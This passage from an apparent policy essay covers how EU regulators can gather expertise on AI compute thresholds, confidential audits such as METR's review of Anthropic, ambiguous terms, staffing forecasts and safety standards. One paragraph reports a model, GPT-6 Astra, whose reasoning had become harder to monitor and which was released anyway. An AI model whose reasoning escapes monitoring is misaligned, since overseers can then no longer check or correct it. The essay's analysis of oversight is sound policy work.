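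Volunteers can take over some of the testing. According to Uuk, the AI Office has a draft form for assessing how certain high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights, and it invited organisations that use such systems to try it. The AI Office could do the same with a compute worksheet. But the volunteers will probably be the companies with the best records, so the trial might miss the difficulties of a small developer that logged almost nothing.

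### Evidence that the public can't see

An expert who gets access to a company's records usually has to promise not to publish them. Anthropic let METR see confidential information but kept the right to remove it from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

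METR negotiated the right to publish its main conclusions, to say that Anthropic had removed material, and to say whether a finding depended significantly on what was missing. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

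Access can make a difference even when the public sees little of the result. METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thinks those models might plausibly have crossed their early-warning threshold.

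A regulator could publish compute figures in a form that reveals less about each company, such as the number of models between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If there are 30, researchers get useful data and competitors learn little. But if only one model exceeds 10^27 FLOP, competitors can probably guess whose it is, and the largest models are the ones the public most wants to know about.

Confidential reporting to a regulator also has limits. Casper and colleagues want detailed, itemised reports, but acknowledge that sending them to a government creates a security risk. Anyone who stole the reports of five leading developers would learn a great deal about how to train an advanced model.

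### Words with more than one meaning

People use the word "model" in different ways. Casper and colleagues call GPT-4o a model and ChatGPT running GPT-4o a system, while most people would call both models. An engineer who saves twenty versions during training may call them twenty models, but under the Commission's guidelines they are probably all stages of one model. Casper and colleagues suggest that legislators may prefer to regulate developers or families of related models. That would make the distinction less important, but someone would have to define a family.

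The word "training" causes more serious mistakes. Engineers often use it to mean the runs that change a model's weights, and treat generating data with another model as a separate job. Even if both people use the word correctly, a lawyer who asks an engineer how much compute "training" took could get a figure that leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, and wrongly conclude that the model is below the EU threshold.

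"Cumulative" compute could mean the total used in one training run, everything a company used on a project, or whatever contributed to the final model. These readings lead to very different totals, and Erben and colleagues list the term among the problems that need clarification. People also use the word "frontier" differently. Sacks used it for companies with the largest models, while McCandlish pointed to smaller ones that had advanced what AI can do.

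Worked examples help more than definitions, because a lawyer and an engineer can both do the calculation and check whether they agree. The Commission does this well with its example of generating 100 answers and keeping 10, but its annex has no comparable example for reinforcement learning. People make some errors however a term is defined, as when one law firm's summary described total compute as a speed.

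### Political choices in technical form

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test doesn't show whether Astra is unable to do the task or merely unwilling. OpenAI counts the refusal as if Astra had completed the task, because it would rather overestimate a dangerous ability than miss one. This is a cautious choice between two kinds of error, but the company's report presents it like any other detail of the method.

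OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model because it considered the model's behaviour safe enough. More research could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but it couldn't determine how much of that change the public should accept.

Compute rules contain choices of the same kind. The Commission's 30% margin involves policy as well as measurement, because a wider margin makes compliance easier for developers but increases the chance of missing a model that should be covered. Experts can calculate both effects, but the Commission has to decide how to trade one against the other.

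Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development at which such choices arise. Developers would have to say what they decided at each point and why, but they would remain free to choose. The Office could then compare companies and question the ones that stand out. This would make the choices visible, but a company with good lawyers could write a plausible reason for every one. The list also doesn't settle who should make the choices.

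Officials sometimes want experts to decide a political question. A threshold is easier to defend in public if a panel of scientists recommended it.

### One number when the answer is a range

A law needs a single threshold and an office needs a definite number of staff, but Kumar and Manning forecast a range of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. An official who asks for a single number will probably get the median and plan for that.

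Suppose one employee can handle two models. Staffing for the median forecast would require 83 employees, with about a 50% chance of a shortage because half of the simulations gave a higher count of models. Reducing that chance to about 5% would require 153 employees. The forecast doesn't show whether the extra 70 salaries are worth it, but it helps the official ask how much risk of a shortage the government is willing to accept.

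A public report can also leave out the range behind an estimate. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

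An honest estimate can have a wide range. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the benchmark data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether a rule with a threshold of exactly 2 took effect would have depended on the choice of analysis.

Experts can make a range of estimates easier to use by saying which decisions it affects. An official can ignore the uncertainty if every figure in the range leads to the same decision. If different figures would lead to different decisions, the official knows what is worth measuring more carefully.

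### The argument over missing standards

In mid-2026, AI researchers argued about whether the safety community had failed to give governments usable technical standards. Critics said that researchers had warned about advanced AI for years, but that when governments became interested, they had little to adopt except a threshold based on the number of operations used to train a model.

The criticism is largely fair for compute counting. The first public guide to counting came from industry in 2024, after policymakers had chosen both the American and European thresholds, and the academic proposals followed in 2025. Researchers could have worked out much earlier whether to count rejected data or a shared base model, since this mostly requires careful thought and a few invented examples.

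One reply is that good standards come from experience. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* argues that "you cannot purely think your way to safety", just as nobody could have invented the cybersecurity industry when software was new. This is convincing for tests of dangerous abilities and for methods of controlling a model, because researchers can't develop these properly without capable models to study. It is less convincing for the rules for counting training compute, except where a technique such as large-scale reinforcement learning was new or secret.

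Researchers had also proposed standards other than compute. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) suggested agreeing in advance on which abilities would require stronger safeguards. In its example, the trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This describes the danger much better than a threshold of 10^26 operations does, but to use it in a law, a regulator would need a test of that chance that two competent evaluators would score the same way.

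Such tests were still a problem at the end of 2026. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) looks at proposals to make companies argue convincingly that a model is safe before they deploy it. He thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make such an argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, which makes it hard to write an industry standard. A government that adopted one too early might approve unsafe models.

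Each side therefore has a point, but about a different standard. By 2024, the safety community could have supplied better rules for counting training compute but probably not a reliable capability test, which helps explain why legislators chose compute. Politics also mattered. Governor Newsom vetoed California's broader bill in September 2024 after both chambers had passed it.

### Remedies

Seconding staff to developers would help most with missing information. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to require embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. An official who sat with a training team for three months would learn which records exist and what the engineers mean by "training".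 But placing two people at each of ten companies would take up 20 of the AI Office's 36 evaluators. Seconded staff might also adopt the company's views, so the Office should move them regularly and stop them from taking a job there soon afterwards.

Borrowing engineers from companies is cheaper for the regulator but riskier. The engineers could explain how training works and help test a draft, but they shouldn't vote on a rule or see a competitor's records.

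Paying the Scientific Panel's rapporteurs lets them set aside time for work they would otherwise fit around other jobs. They are paid only for tasks that the AI Office requests. If they were also paid for work that the Panel starts itself, members could examine a counting rule even when the Office would rather they didn't. Public pay is unlikely to match what AI companies offer, so it will attract academics more easily than engineers.

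Declarations of interest take little effort, and they should include funders as well as employers. They would let officials notice when everyone they have consulted depends on the same few sources of money, though they wouldn't remove the bias of an expert whose research depends on an AI company or a campaign group.

For access under confidentiality, the main improvement would be to give the regulator, rather than the company, the final decision on redactions. A developer could ask the regulator to remove a passage and explain what harm publishing it would do. The regulator would publish a short description of anything it removed. Companies may share less if they lose control over publication, so this works only where the regulator can demand the records by law.

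The easiest remedy would be for policymakers to give written reasons when they reject advice. Casper and colleagues read the AI Office's April 2025 draft as supporting the inclusion of parent models when counting compute for distillation. The final annex excludes the compute used to train those models and gives no reason. With a one-paragraph explanation, the experts would have known whether to work next on double counting, tracing compute or something else.
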